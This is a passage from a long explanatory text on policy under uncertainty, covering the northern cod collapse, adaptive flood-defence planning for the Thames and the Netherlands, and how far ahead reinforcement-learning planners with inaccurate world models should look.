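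The catch rate had risen partly because the fleet had become more efficient. A catch rate can also stay high while a stock shrinks. If half the fish disappear and the rest gather in half the area, a trawler that finds them will catch as much per hour as before. Oceans North's *Twenty-seven years after the cod collapse, we still haven't learned our lesson* (2019) reports that the offshore fleet was still catching well in the late 1980s, but in a smaller area further south. Inshore crews, who used traps and nets close to land, were working harder, but their catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986.

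The 1986 survey then found far more cod than the surveys of the previous two years. The water had been unusually cold in 1984 and 1985, so the scientists had a plausible reason to distrust the low counts and accept the high one. In 1987 they estimated the stock of fish aged four and over at about 1.5 million tonnes. Later analysis supported their doubts about the two low counts but also showed that the 1986 count was too high. By 1990 they had concluded that the stock in 1986 was only about 60% of their earlier estimate. With an error of that size, a quota meant to take 16% of the fish would take about 27%.

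Annual revision did not remove this error, because each new quota relied on the same misleading catch rates. The scientists corrected it in their early 1989 assessment, which implied a catch of 125,000 tonnes. The minister set the quota at 235,000, hoping to limit job losses and keep the stock at about the same size. The 12% cut from the previous quota may have looked substantial, but the new quota was still 88% above the catch the assessment implied.

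In 1990 an independent panel under Leslie Harris urged an immediate reduction in fishing. The government accepted the panel's basic principles but rejected a further cut to that year's quota. Canada was also using a "50% rule" to gradually reduce fishing pressure on groundfish to its target. *Report on the Status of Groundfish Stocks in the Canadian Northwest Atlantic* records that the rule failed because fishing pressure kept rising and stocks kept shrinking. Such partial corrections work only if they take effect faster than the problem worsens.

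Forecasts were optimistic until shortly before the fishery closed. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod* reproduces one that predicted the stock would keep growing if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes, because the fish born in 1986 and 1987 seemed plentiful. Between 1991 and 1992, the estimate of harvestable cod fell by 500,000 tonnes. On 2 July 1992, the government announced a two-year moratorium on a fishery that had supported about 31,000 jobs.

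Scientists have disagreed about how much of the collapse was due to fishing. Some thought that unusually cold water had killed many cod in the winter of 1991. Myers and Cadigan (1994) tested this idea in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*. They noted that if a survey overestimates the three-year-olds in some year, it usually overestimates the four-year-olds too. Once they allowed for these shared errors, they found no support for a sudden die-off in data up to 1992. The decline seemed to have begun in 1985, and fishing alone was heavy enough to explain it. By 1989, fishing was removing older cod at a rate that would kill at least 63% of them in a year.

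The Canadian government's current model gives natural deaths a larger role. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural deaths rose sharply in the early 1990s, when capelin, a small fish that cod eat, also collapsed. But the model shows that fishing killed more cod than natural causes did for most of the period from the 1950s to the 1980s.

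### Cod in 2026

The moratorium was meant to last two years but lasted 32, although small inshore fisheries operated for most of that time. The government ended it in 2024 and set a commercial quota of 18,000 tonnes. It then raised the quota to 38,000 tonnes for 2025–26 (Government of Canada, *Contributing to a stronger economy for Newfoundland and Labrador*, 2025) and to 59,000 for 2026–27 (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach*), more than tripling it in two years.

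According to the 2026 assessment, the spawning stock is an estimated 542,000 tonnes (95% range 423,000 to 696,000) and has a 70% chance of being in the "healthy zone", which starts at 80% of the stock that would produce the maximum sustainable yield. Scientists have lowered that benchmark, and the assessment acknowledges that the stock's status has tended to improve more than the amount of fish alone would justify. As with the wetland, a shifting baseline can make a poor state look acceptable.

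The assessment's estimate of the northern cod spawning stock nearly doubled between 2022 and 2026, so Oceana Canada's *Improved Northern Cod Outlook Doesn't Mean Recovery* (2026) goes too far in arguing that the new label does not reflect a meaningful increase in cod. The conservation group's stronger point is that scientists would have called the same amount of fish critically depleted a few years ago.

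The evidence also conflicts again, because fishers have returned fewer tags from marked cod than scientists expected. This would imply lighter fishing than the catches and surveys indicate. The scientists left out tagging data from 2020 onwards to stabilise the model, but they do not know why the returns fell.

Oceana Canada's *Northern Cod and Capelin Quota Decisions Prioritize Short-term Gains Over Long-term Abundance* (2026) estimates that all fishing combined will now remove more than 65,000 tonnes a year. In the assessment, a catch of about 64,000 tonnes carries a 44% chance that the stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, and a 5% chance that it will be in the critical zone. If the model is right, these odds are much better than those of 1989. Two neighbouring cod stocks have done worse. The stock off southern Newfoundland has been in the critical zone since 2000, and Fisheries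 and Oceans Canada (2026) reports that the northern Gulf of St. Lawrence stock has been there since 1990.

### Overuse without a rival

Most of the northern cod catch came from waters that one government controlled, so the tragedy of the commons, which people often use to explain overfishing, was only part of the cause. In a tragedy of the commons, each boat takes too much because others would take whatever it left. This applied just outside the 200-mile line, where European fleets kept fishing. Canada estimated that foreign boats took about 49,000 tonnes there in 1991.

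*Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons* reports an experiment in which the Norwegian researcher Erling Moxnes tested whether people would overuse a resource if they had no rivals. Each of the 83 participants, most of them from Norway's fishing sector, managed a simulated fish stock that had never been fished. They had exclusive rights to their stocks, so any fish they left in the sea would still be theirs later. Even so, they built fleets that were 60% too large on average and reduced the stock to 15% below its best level.

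*Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource* (Moxnes, 1996) describes a second experiment, in which participants set reindeer quotas for a district where earlier herds had already eaten most of the lichen. All of them allowed too much grazing. Moxnes attributed this to static thinking, meaning they did not account for how the lichen would change over time.

Suppose the district has 100 tonnes of lichen, which grows by 10 tonnes a year, and 1,500 reindeer eat 15 tonnes a year. A manager may cut the herd to 1,200 expecting the lichen to recover, but those animals still eat 12 tonnes a year, so the lichen only shrinks more slowly, to 98 tonnes after a year. To reverse the loss, she has to cut the herd below 1,000, and if less lichen also means less growth, every year of delay lowers that number.

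These managers had a long-run goal but misunderstood the system, like Sterman's players, who mismanaged their stock of beer because they overlooked deliveries still on the way. Exclusive rights did not help the managers understand the system better. Nobody in the experiments played with rivals for comparison, so the results do not show that rivalry is harmless. A real owner might also learn more over a career than a participant can in one session.

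### Early-warning indicators

A system close to a threshold often recovers more slowly from small disturbances. In the lake model, a small disturbance loses half its effect in about a year and a half when inputs are 0.01, in more than three years at 0.06, and in about seven years at 0.07. As recovery slows, each year's level resembles the previous year's more closely, and the swings get wider. Researchers hope to detect these changes before the system reaches the threshold, even if they do not know where it is.

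Contamin and Ellison (2009) tested six such indicators on a model of a polluted lake. The indicator based on rapid fluctuations in the data gave the earliest warning, and it worked even with incomplete information about what was driving the lake. But whether a warning comes early enough depends on the system's inertia, or how slowly it responds once managers act. For example, ten years' warning is little use if farm soils will keep leaking phosphorus for twenty years.

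The indicators also need long records, because a recovery time of seven years is hard to measure with ten years of data. Carpenter and a colleague used 30 years of phosphorus records to estimate the chance of crossing a threshold in Lake Mendota, Wisconsin, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency.

False alarms are another difficulty. Suppose 5 lakes in 100 are near a threshold, and an indicator flags 80% of those and 20% of the others. It will flag 23 lakes, of which only 4 are in danger. Acting on all 23 may still be sensible if the action costs little and a murky lake would do great damage, but officials will often find that they acted unnecessarily.

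For fish, simpler signs may be more useful. Hutchings and Ferguson's *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries* lists several that preceded the northern cod collapse and might apply to other fisheries: falling catch rates in fixed nets and traps, rising effort, a shift towards smaller fish, and more unreported catches. Several of these were visible at the time. For years, research surveys had also indicated a smaller stock than commercial catch rates did, and scientists had usually chosen an estimate midway between the two. An indicator is more likely to change a decision if managers agree beforehand what they will do when it reaches a certain value.

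### Safety margins

Managers can also stay well clear of a dangerous threshold without knowing exactly where it is. Walters and Maguire (1996), in *Lessons for Stock Assessment from the Northern Cod Collapse*, recommend lower harvest targets than fisheries had usually adopted, especially where estimates of the stock are uncertain. If Canada had aimed to take 10% of the cod instead of 16%, the same overestimate would have led it to take about 17%, close to the original target. But in every year when the estimate was correct, the lower target would have reduced the planned catch by more than a third.

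Such a margin covers errors up to a certain size, and managers have to guess that size from experience that may not include the worst case. Walters and Maguire therefore suggest closing large areas to fishing, which limits the share of the stock that boats can reach. If half the cod always stay inside closed areas, the fleet cannot take more than half, however wrong the estimate is. But cod migrate, and a fleet shut out of one area will fish harder in another. Walters and Maguire consider it a major challenge for fisheries science to predict the effects of such closures.

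## Large changes that small steps cannot reach

Safety margins make sense when conditions beyond a threshold are worse, but sometimes the conditions there are better. A government that takes only small steps never reaches them, because the first steps do harm. Lindblom admitted that his method could overlook an excellent policy in this way.

### Two changes that work only together

Suppose a town has free parking and few buses. It is considering a parking charge and a frequent bus service, and scores each combination by its overall value to residents.

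| | Few buses | Frequent buses |
|---|---|---|
| Free parking | 50 | 44 |
| Parking charge | 40 | 65 |

A charge for driving into town keeps shoppers away if there is no other way to get there. Frequent buses run nearly empty without the charge, because driving costs less. An official who tries one change at a time will therefore reject both and keep the present policy. That policy is a local optimum, better than every policy one change away but not the best available.

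Better measurement would not help him. Two perfectly controlled trials would show that the charge alone lowers the score by 10 points and the buses alone lower it by 6, so he would expect a score of 34 from doing both. Doing both would actually score 65, because each change makes the other more useful. If the town followed Popper's advice to change one institution at a time, it would stay where it is.

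Doing a little of both doesn't work either. If the town introduces a fraction *x* of the charge and a fraction *y* of the extra buses, suppose the score is

50 − 10*x* − 6*y* + 31*xy*.

Completing a tenth of each change gives 48.7, a quarter gives 47.9, and half gives 49.75. The town gains only if it completes more than about 52% of each change.

The official could still make one change at a time if he looked two decisions ahead. He would start with the buses, accept a score of 44 for a year, then add the charge and reach 65. The town would lose 6 points in the first year and gain 15 in every later one. This works only if he values those later years and the council does not cancel the buses when it reviews their first year.

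### How linked choices trap a search

In *Adaptation on Rugged Landscapes*, Levinthal (1997) simulated organisations that face many linked choices. He described each organisation by a string of yes-or-no features, such as whether it makes its own parts. Organisations improved mainly by local search, changing one feature at a time and keeping the change if it raised their performance. Levinthal varied how many other features affected each feature's value.

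Ten such features give 1,024 possible forms of organisation. If the features do not affect one another, every organisation can improve them separately and reach the same best form in ten changes or fewer. At the other extreme, the value of each feature depends on all the others, so changing one feature gives an essentially random new score. A form is then a local optimum if it scores higher than the ten forms that differ from it by one feature. The chance of that is 1 in 11, so there are about 93 local optima on average. An organisation that always makes the best single change will typically get stuck at one of them after one or two changes.

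Levinthal found that an organisation's form at its founding had a lasting effect, so two organisations could remain different even in the same environment. When the environment changed, organisations with tightly linked features failed at high rates, because improving one part damaged others.

These simulations show how a search can get trapped, but not how often governments get trapped. Real officials may know that two policies depend on each other, as the town's council probably would, and can then change them together. The difficult cases are those where nobody has noticed the link.

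### Projects with a minimum size

Some policies have no useful smaller version. Schulman (1975), in *Nonincremental Policy Making*, objected that political scientists treated policy as divisible, with governments handing out benefits piece by piece. A Moon landing can't be divided this way, because half the budget would not land anyone, whereas half the budget for school meals might still feed half the children.

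Schulman's main example was the US space programme. He argued that such a project needs a minimum of money, staff and political support to succeed, and that it tends to grow or decay instead of settling at a moderate size.

The programme's later history partly supports him. Logsdon (2014) recounts in *Lessons from the Past* that about two weeks after the first Moon landing in July 1969, NASA proposed a human mission to Mars that would leave Earth on 12 November 1981. The plan was decisively rejected within six months. NASA's share of federal spending fell from about 4.4% in 1966 to about 1% in 1975, then stayed near that level for roughly two decades. This looks more like a stable, moderate size than continued decay.

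A large goal also does not require a single large commitment. NASA flew one-person capsules, then two-person ones, then several test flights before attempting a Moon landing. Congress voted on NASA's budget every year, and the government could have stopped at any of those votes. But it could not judge the programme by each year's practical benefits, because most of the value depended on a landing years away.

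### Fast and slow reform after communism

After communist rule collapsed in eastern Europe and the Soviet Union, governments had to free prices, open trade, control inflation and change who owned firms. Some economists wanted them to do as much as possible at once, while others preferred a gradual sequence.

The argument for speed relied partly on links between reforms. Kevin Murphy, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny showed in 1992 how freeing only some prices can do harm. Suppose a state factory would gain 300 from a load of timber but may pay no more than the official price of 100. A private furniture maker would gain only 120 from the same load but is free to offer 110. The sawmill sells to the furniture maker, and the economy loses the difference of 180 between the two gains. If the state had kept control of deliveries, or had let everyone bid, the factory would have got the timber.

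Mathias Dewatripont and Gérard Roland argued in 1995 that uncertainty favours introducing reforms gradually. If voters can stop after the first reform, they are more willing to let the government try it, an instance of the quasi-option value discussed earlier. This works best when voters can learn something about the later reforms from the first, whereas the town's first year of empty buses would have misled them.

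China's dual-track system let it free prices gradually without diverting supplies. A steel mill still had to deliver a fixed amount to the state at the official price, but could sell anything above that at the market price. If the mill owed 100 tonnes and made 120, its usual customers still got their steel and the mill had a reason to produce more. Lawrence Lau, Yingyi Qian and Roland later described this as reform without losers. The system works only if the state can enforce the deliveries, since the mill would earn more by selling all 120 tonnes on the market.

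The broad record gives each side something to cite.

| Country | Approach | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Poland | Freed most prices and trade in January 1990, but privatised large firms slowly | Fell for two years, then passed its 1989 level around 1996 |
| Russia | Freed most prices in January 1992 and privatised thousands of firms within about two years | Fell by roughly 40% by 1998 |
| Uzbekistan | Reformed slowly | Fell less than in other former Soviet republics |
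| China | Reformed gradually from 1978 | Grew by nearly 10% a year for three decades |
| Vietnam | Freed most prices in 1989, but kept many state firms | Kept growing |

Jeffrey Sachs and Wing Thye Woo argued in 1994 that China's starting point mattered more than its gradualism. About 70% of its workers were in agriculture, so new firms could hire people from farms without first dismantling state industry. Vietnam, which was also mostly agricultural, freed its prices quickly and grew too. Uzbekistan's economic decline was mild, which the economist Jeromin Zettelmeyer attributed largely to its cotton, its low level of industry and its self-sufficiency in energy.

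Statistical comparisons have not settled the matter. In *Does Reform Work?* (2011), Jan Babecký and Nauro Campos collected more than 300 estimates of the effect of reform on growth from 43 studies. About a third were positive and statistically significant, a third were negative and significant, and the rest were not significant. The effect is hard to measure partly because growth also affects reform. A government whose economy is shrinking may abandon its plans. Countries that expected to join the European Union also had further reasons to reform and to attract investors.

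Researchers also disagree about harms other than lost output. David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee (2009) associated mass privatisation with a rise of about 13% in deaths among working-age men. John Earle and Christopher Gerry replied that the result was fragile and disappeared when they corrected the data.

"Fast" and "slow" are poor labels for these countries. Poland moved fast on prices and slowly on large firms, and defenders of rapid reform often describe Russia's reform as incomplete. The comparison does not establish that one speed is generally better. The narrower lesson about timber is probably more useful. A government that frees some prices needs either to free the related ones too or to be able to enforce deliveries at the prices it still controls.

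### Mixed scanning

Etzioni proposed mixed scanning in 1967 as a way to find distant options without analysing everything. He compared it to watching the weather with two cameras. A wide-angle camera covers the whole sky in little detail, and a second camera zooms in on the areas where the first shows something unusual.

A government would first list the main alternatives, including ones that seem far-fetched. It would drop any with a crippling objection, such as a lack of means or a conflict with its basic values, and examine the rest more closely until one was left. Officials would then proceed in small steps. They would repeat the wide review at set intervals, and sooner if the steps kept going badly.

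In the parking example, a wide review would roughly compare all four combinations and find that the one with both changes deserved more study. Etzioni thought that many apparently incremental decisions carried out an earlier fundamental one. For example, once the government had decided to go to the Moon, yearly votes on NASA's budget helped carry out that decision.

*The Value of Moderate Obsession* simulates firms searching locally on a payoff landscape with many peaks. Each firm weighs a preferred direction against the immediate payoff. Firms moderately attached to their direction did better than those that followed only the local payoff or held to their direction too firmly. A preferred direction can carry a firm across a dip in payoff, but too strong an attachment makes it ignore useful feedback.

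Etzioni's method leaves officials to judge how often to review a wide range of options and how many resources to devote to the review. If the review is rough, they can also discard a good option whose advantages appear only in detail.

### Adaptive pathways

Adaptive pathways are a more exact way to combine short commitments with long foresight. Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues developed the method in *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013) for problems such as protecting the Rhine delta, where nobody can give reliable probabilities for sea levels or river flows a century ahead.

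Planners first set a measurable objective and list the actions that might meet it. For each action, they find the tipping point, the condition under which it stops meeting the objective. Suppose a dike gives enough protection until the sea has risen by 50 cm. That takes 100 years at 5 mm a year and 50 years at 10 mm a year. Only the date of the tipping point, which Haasnoot and colleagues call the action's sell-by date, depends on the scenario, and a rough range of dates is enough for planning.

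The planners then draw a map of the routes from one action to the next. It resembles a metro map, with transfer stations where they can change to another action and terminals where an action no longer works. In an example from the paper, the current policy fails after four years and four actions could replace it.

| Action | How long it works |
|---|---|
| A | At least 100 years in every scenario |
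| B | About five years, then the planners must switch to A, C or D |
| C | At least 100 years, except in scenario X, where they must switch to A, B or D |
| D | At least 100 years in every scenario |

The map has nine routes, and a scorecard compares their costs and side effects. Actions A and D look safest, but starting with a cheaper action could be better if the planners can switch in time. The map also shows lock-ins, where an early choice makes later ones unavailable or expensive.

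Next, planners choose the quantities they will monitor, called signposts, and the values at which they will act, called triggers. They carry out the first action and prepare for the others, but wait for a trigger before starting them. A plan can therefore cover a century but commit the government only to its next few steps.

### When to set the trigger

A trigger has to occur well before the tipping point. If a barrier takes 15 years to build and officials confirm the trigger five years after it occurs, it must occur at least 20 years before they need the barrier. For a barrier needed in 2070, the trigger must occur by 2050 and construction must start by 2055. Any years spent choosing a site, getting permission and raising money add to those 20.

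Planners usually have to express the trigger as a condition, because they do not know the date. Suppose the existing defences are good enough until the sea has risen 60 cm, the sea is rising 6 mm a year, and a new barrier takes 20 years to build. The sea will rise 12 cm during construction, so the trigger should be 48 cm. If the rise then speeds up to 12 mm a year, the sea will reach 60 cm after only ten years, ten years before the barrier is finished.

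Planning for the faster rate would put the trigger at 36 cm. If the rise stays slow, the trigger comes 40 years before the tipping point and the barrier is ready 20 years early. At a discount rate of 3% a year, completing a £20 billion barrier 20 years too soon costs about £9 billion, valued at the earlier date. Whether planning for the faster rate is worth that cost depends on how likely the faster rise is and how much damage a late barrier would allow.

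### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has followed a plan of this kind since 2012. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates in the east of the city, closes when a high tide or storm threatens the lower walls upstream. The Environment Agency, which runs the barrier, checks indicators such as the condition of the defences every five years and updates the plan every ten, according to its *Taking an adaptive approach*. The plan protects about 1.4 million people.

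The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* lists seven long-term options, including improving the present barrier, adding areas to store flood water, and building a new barrier further downstream. The final heights of the walls are fixed, but the deadlines for reaching them can change with the climate projections. One visible drawback of keeping all the options open is that the agency intends to secure land for every one of them until it chooses.

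The first full update came in 2023. The table draws on the Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* and on Climate London's *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023).

| Task | Deadline in 2012 plan | Deadline after 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose a long-term option | 2050 | 2040 |
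| Have that option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The agency brought the choice forward to allow more time for planning and approval. It had favoured two of the options, but a new economic review showed smaller differences in costs and benefits among the options, so it kept them all open.

The signposts led to different decisions about the barrier and the upstream walls. Climate London reports that sea level was rising about as fast as the original plan had assumed, which gave no reason to replace the barrier before 2070. But staff were having to close the barrier more often. Raising the upstream walls would let higher tides through safely and reduce closures, so the deadline for that work moved.

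Thames Barrier closures are a noisy signal. Rosanes, in *London flood insurance rests on a barrier that may fail sooner*, counts more than 221 since 1982, or about five a year, but 50 came in the winter of 2013–14. The agency aims for no more than about 50 a year, to leave time for maintenance. Carbon Brief explained that the agency did not treat that winter as a breach because the limit is an average over time. That was reasonable, but averaging delays evidence of a rise. If closures rise steadily, a ten-year average runs about four and a half years behind the current number, and a five-year review cycle can add almost five more years.

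In August 2026, The Greenwich Wire (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that senior agency officials had told ministers the Thames Barrier might need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Heavier use was wearing it out faster, and closures could reach 50 a year by 2035. A new barrier could take up to 30 years to build and cost at least £20 billion.

| Year London needs the new barrier | Latest start if it takes 30 years |
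|---|---|
| 2070 | 2040 |
| 2060 | 2030 |
| 2050 | 2020 |

The official schedule leaves exactly 30 years between the choice and the deadline. If the officials are right about 2050 and the work takes the full 30 years, the latest starting date has already passed. The original Thames Barrier took about as long. A disastrous flood in 1953 led to pressure to build it, but construction didn't begin until 21 years later, in 1974, and the barrier opened in 1984, about 31 years after the flood.

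The parts of the plan also depend on one another. According to Rosanes, some agency staff doubt that the upstream work is feasible, because so many landowners have to take part. If that work is delayed, the barrier will close more often and wear out sooner, so the agency will have to choose a replacement earlier.

The agency published a summary of its 15-year monitoring review in the same month as the newspaper report. It told the Financial Times that it was assessing options for upgrading or replacing the barrier.

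### The Dutch Delta Programme

The Netherlands also started with a large commitment. The flood of 1953 killed more than 1,800 people there, and the dams, dikes and storm barriers that followed took about half a century to complete, as Climate Change Post notes. The current Delta Programme, which began in 2010, tries to act before a disaster. A commissioner proposes measures every year, a dedicated fund pays for them, and the government reviews the main strategies every six years.

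The adaptive approach changed Dutch plans for the IJsselmeer, the country's largest lake. In 2008 a government committee recommended letting the lake rise by as much as 1.5 metres, so that water could still drain into a higher sea and the country would have more fresh water in droughts. That would have required extensive work around the shore. In 2014 the government chose instead to keep the average winter level unchanged until at least 2050 and pump water out when necessary, with a small rise still possible later. Pumps can be added in stages, whereas raising the lake would have committed every town around it to the higher level.

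The first six-year review, in 2020, adjusted some measures but kept the main strategies, and the government scheduled the second for 2026. The decision about the lake was a change of direction, but it came from further study before anyone had built the larger scheme. It therefore gives little evidence about whether the government would switch when a trigger was reached.

### Testing a plan in many futures

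Robust decision making is a method for finding weaknesses in a plan before anyone carries it out. Robert Lempert and others at RAND, an American research organisation, developed it. Analysts run a proposed plan through hundreds or thousands of simulated futures and look for what the failures have in common. They then change the plan and test it again. They do not need to agree beforehand on which future is most likely.

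Analysts often compare plans by regret, the gap between a plan's result and the best result available in the same future. In this invented example, costs are in billions of pounds and include construction and flood damage.

| Plan | Slow sea-level rise | Medium rise | Fast rise | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low wall | 2 | 10 | 20 | 11 |
| High wall | 9 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| Low wall, raised when a trigger fires | 3 | 8 | 11 | 2 |

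The adaptive plan is the best of the three only in the medium future, but it is never far from the best. If the town raises the wall ten years late and the plan's cost in the fast future increases from 11 to 18, its largest regret becomes 9, and the high wall is the safer choice. A useful test would therefore vary how promptly officials act as well as how fast the sea rises.

Planners can use adaptive pathways to set out a sequence of actions and robust decision making to find where that sequence fails. Both methods depend on the range of futures analysts include. For example, a model of the Thames that varied the sea level but assumed the gates would wear at a constant rate could not have produced the problem reported in 2026.

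### No real change of route yet

None of this shows that officials will switch routes when the time comes. In London, the agency has used monitoring to revise deadlines and reopen options, which might not have happened under an ordinary fixed plan, but it has not yet had to leave one route for another. Haasnoot and colleagues tested their method on a simulated Rhine delta. They quote an earlier warning that following a single plan over time cannot prove a planning method works "unless there is a competing parallel plan", and London has no parallel plan that kept the 2012 deadlines.

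Modelers usually assume that officials will act when a trigger is reached. But officials have often had the evidence and chosen not to act on it, as with Canada's 1989 cod quota and the refused releases from Glen Canyon Dam. Deciding to build a £20 billion barrier would be harder than either of those decisions, because the government would have to start paying decades before most of the benefit arrived.

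The Environment Agency plans to reassess its options by 2030. If London needs a new barrier by 2060 and construction takes 30 years, the government would have to begin work in 2030.

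## How far ahead an AI planner should look with an inaccurate model

Unlike London's flood planners, engineers who build AI planners can run the same planner on the same task hundreds of times, change only how far ahead it looks, and compare the results.

These planners use a world model to predict where many possible sequences of actions would lead. They score each sequence by its predicted rewards, which are numbers that designers attach to outcomes, and pick the one with the highest score. Most planners count later rewards for less. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the score is

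*r*₀ + γ·*r*₁ + γ²·*r*₂ + …

If every reward is 1, the discounted rewards add up to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. Researchers call this sum the effective horizon. It is 100 steps when γ is 0.99 and 10 steps when γ is 0.9. A reward 50 steps away keeps about 60% of its value when γ is 0.99 but only about 0.5% when γ is 0.9.

Designers can judge a planner by one discount factor and have it plan with another. If they judge results at 0.99 but distrust the world model, they may set the planner to 0.9. It will then choose the same actions as an agent that has the same model but whose objective uses a discount factor of 0.9. When the model improves, the designers will want to raise the first planner's discount factor towards 0.99, but the second agent's should stay at 0.9 because it already matches its objective.

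### The cost of looking too near or too far

In 2015 Nan Jiang and colleagues worked out how much a planner can lose by using a smaller discount factor with a model estimated from limited data. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, restate their result. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the true objective uses γₑ, then with probability 1 − δ the loss is at most

(γₑ − γ) / ((1 − γₑ)(1 − γ)) + (2γ / (1 − γ)²) · √(log(2*SAN*/δ) / 2*m*).

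Here *S* is the number of possible states of the world, *A* is the number of actions, and *m* is how many times the agent has observed each action in each state. *N* is the number of policies (rules that assign an action to every state) that could be best, depending on how the world works.

The first term is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and it equals the difference between the two effective horizons. If the true objective uses a discount factor of 0.99, this term is 0 when the agent plans with 0.99 and 100 − 10 = 90 when it plans with 0.9.

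The second term is the loss from trusting the model. Its factor 1/(1 − γ)² is 100 when γ is 0.9 and 10,000 when γ is 0.99. The horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is squared because a wrong prediction can make the planner misjudge up to a full horizon's worth of reward, and the planner can make such a mistake at every step of the horizon. The term is multiplied by 2 because the model may both overrate the chosen plan and underrate the best one. Halving the term takes four times as many observations.

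The table gives the full bound, at 95% probability, for a problem with ten states and two actions. The planner cannot lose more than 100 in this problem, so any bound above 100 guarantees nothing.

| Discount factor used for planning | 10,000 observations of each action in each state | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 94 | 91 | 90 |
| 0.97 | 114 | 82 | 71 |
| 0.99 | 435 | 138 | 44 |

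The discount factor with the best guarantee rises as the data grow, but the guarantees are weak. Arumugam, Abel and colleagues (2018) calculated in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that, in a world with just ten states, the full horizon has the best guarantee only above about 900,000 observations.

The table uses the paper's estimate of *N*, the number of policies that could be best under some model. When γ is 0, only the immediate reward matters. The planner knows the rewards, so the same policy is best whatever the model predicts, and *N* is 1. With ten states and two actions, *N* could reach 1,024, but in randomly generated problems it rose gradually to about 20 as γ increased. A longer horizon can give the planner more policies to choose from, and so more chances to pick one that looks best only because the model is wrong.

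### Experiments with small amounts of data

Jiang's group also tested the idea on random ten-state problems, and Arumugam and colleagues repeated the test in 2018. They let an agent act at random for 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs, built a model from what it had seen, planned with various discount factors and measured how well each plan did in the true problem. They did this 1,000 times for each number of runs. Intermediate discount factors did best, and the best one rose with the number of runs. The bound gives the correct direction of the effect but greatly overestimates how much data a planner needs.

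Data from related problems can also lengthen the best planning horizon. Khetarpal and colleagues gave the agent only 5 to 50 observations of each action, but combined these with knowledge of how such problems behave on average. The more weight they gave to that knowledge, the longer the best horizon became. An agent that has already worked on many similar tasks can therefore plan further ahead in a new one than its few observations of that task would justify.

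Shortening the horizon is one of several ways to keep a planner from relying too heavily on its model. Arumugam and colleagues also had the planner assume that it would sometimes act at random, which rules out plans that work only if every step goes as predicted. The results closely paralleled those of the first experiment. A moderate amount of randomness worked best, and the planner needed less of it as the data grew.

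### Agents that see only part of the state

The agents in those experiments always knew which state they were in. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) studied agents that did not always know. They generated 10,000 random ten-state problems and sorted the states into ten, eight, six, four, two or one groups, so that the agent could tell only which group it was in. For each version, they found the discount factor beyond which looking further ahead no longer changed the best policy.

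That discount factor tended to fall as the agent observed less of the state. An agent that can't tell any states apart has to take the same action in all of them, so it can't steer towards better states and loses nothing by considering only the immediate reward. An agent that observes the state perfectly also loses nothing by doing this if its actions don't affect what happens next.

They also trained 150 agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, with different discount factors and different amounts of sensor noise. These agents learned directly from experience, without a world model. The longest horizon did best with clean sensors, but a shorter one could do better with moderate noise. With heavy noise, no agent learned the task.

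A cod manager with a poor survey is in a similar position, but she should be careful about drawing the same conclusion. A short horizon does little harm in these problems because the agent has little influence over the future, whereas the manager can destroy the stock even if her survey is poor.

### Longer horizons in simulated robots

*HaM-World* (2026) describes a planner for simulated bodies that normally looks six steps ahead and replans after every step. After training it on four tasks, the researchers left the model unchanged and varied only the lookahead. The scores are total rewards, averaged over three training runs.

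| Task | Score at 6 steps | Best score | Score at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 63.6 (12 steps) | 61.7 |
| Make a cheetah run | 184.4 | 196.2 (14 steps) | 168.1 |
| Spin an object with a finger | 254.0 | 254.0 (6 steps) | 36.0 |
| Reach a target with an arm | 150.6 | 150.6 (6 steps) | 126.0 |

The best lookahead was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. At 20 steps, planning took three to almost five times as long, and performance on the finger task fell by 86%.

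Model error is probably not the only cause of these losses. There are far more possible action sequences of 20 steps than of six, but the planner tried the same number at every lookahead, so it searched the longer plans less thoroughly. It had also gathered its training data while planning six steps ahead, which may have favoured that setting.

A planner can work well with fairly inaccurate predictions, because it needs only to rank the options correctly. *HaM-World* compared its model with a rival, TD-MPC2, by having both score the same 64 action sequences in 600 test situations. Its model ranked the best sequence first in 33% of cases, and TD-MPC2 did so in 15%. However, the HaM-World model's prediction error grew much faster with distance. On the cheetah task, it rose from 1.2 at three steps to 9.5 at twenty, while TD-MPC2's rose from 4.3 to 4.9. Each model's error is measured in its own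 internal units, so the ranking test is the fairer comparison. A fast-growing error also does little harm to a planner that uses only the first six steps and then gets a new observation.

### Batteries and bad forecasts

When a battery is used to trade electricity, a computer can find the exact schedule that maximises predicted profit, so the effects of forecast error can be studied separately from those of poor search. In *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling*, de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues (2026) simulated using batteries to buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Every three hours, the program received a new price forecast and replanned over a fixed horizon.

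The researchers generated artificial prices with patterns taken from Estonian markets and added forecast errors that grew further into the future. They tested horizons of up to 36 hours. The table shows the most profitable horizon, in hours, for the most variable prices based on the balancing market, where grid operators buy power at short notice.

| Time the battery takes to charge fully | Almost no forecast error | Error typical of the day-ahead market | Three times that error | Ten times that error |
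|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 11 | 13 | 6 |
| 8 hours | 35 | 15 | 10 | 6 |
| 24 hours | 35 | 12 | 9 | 4 |

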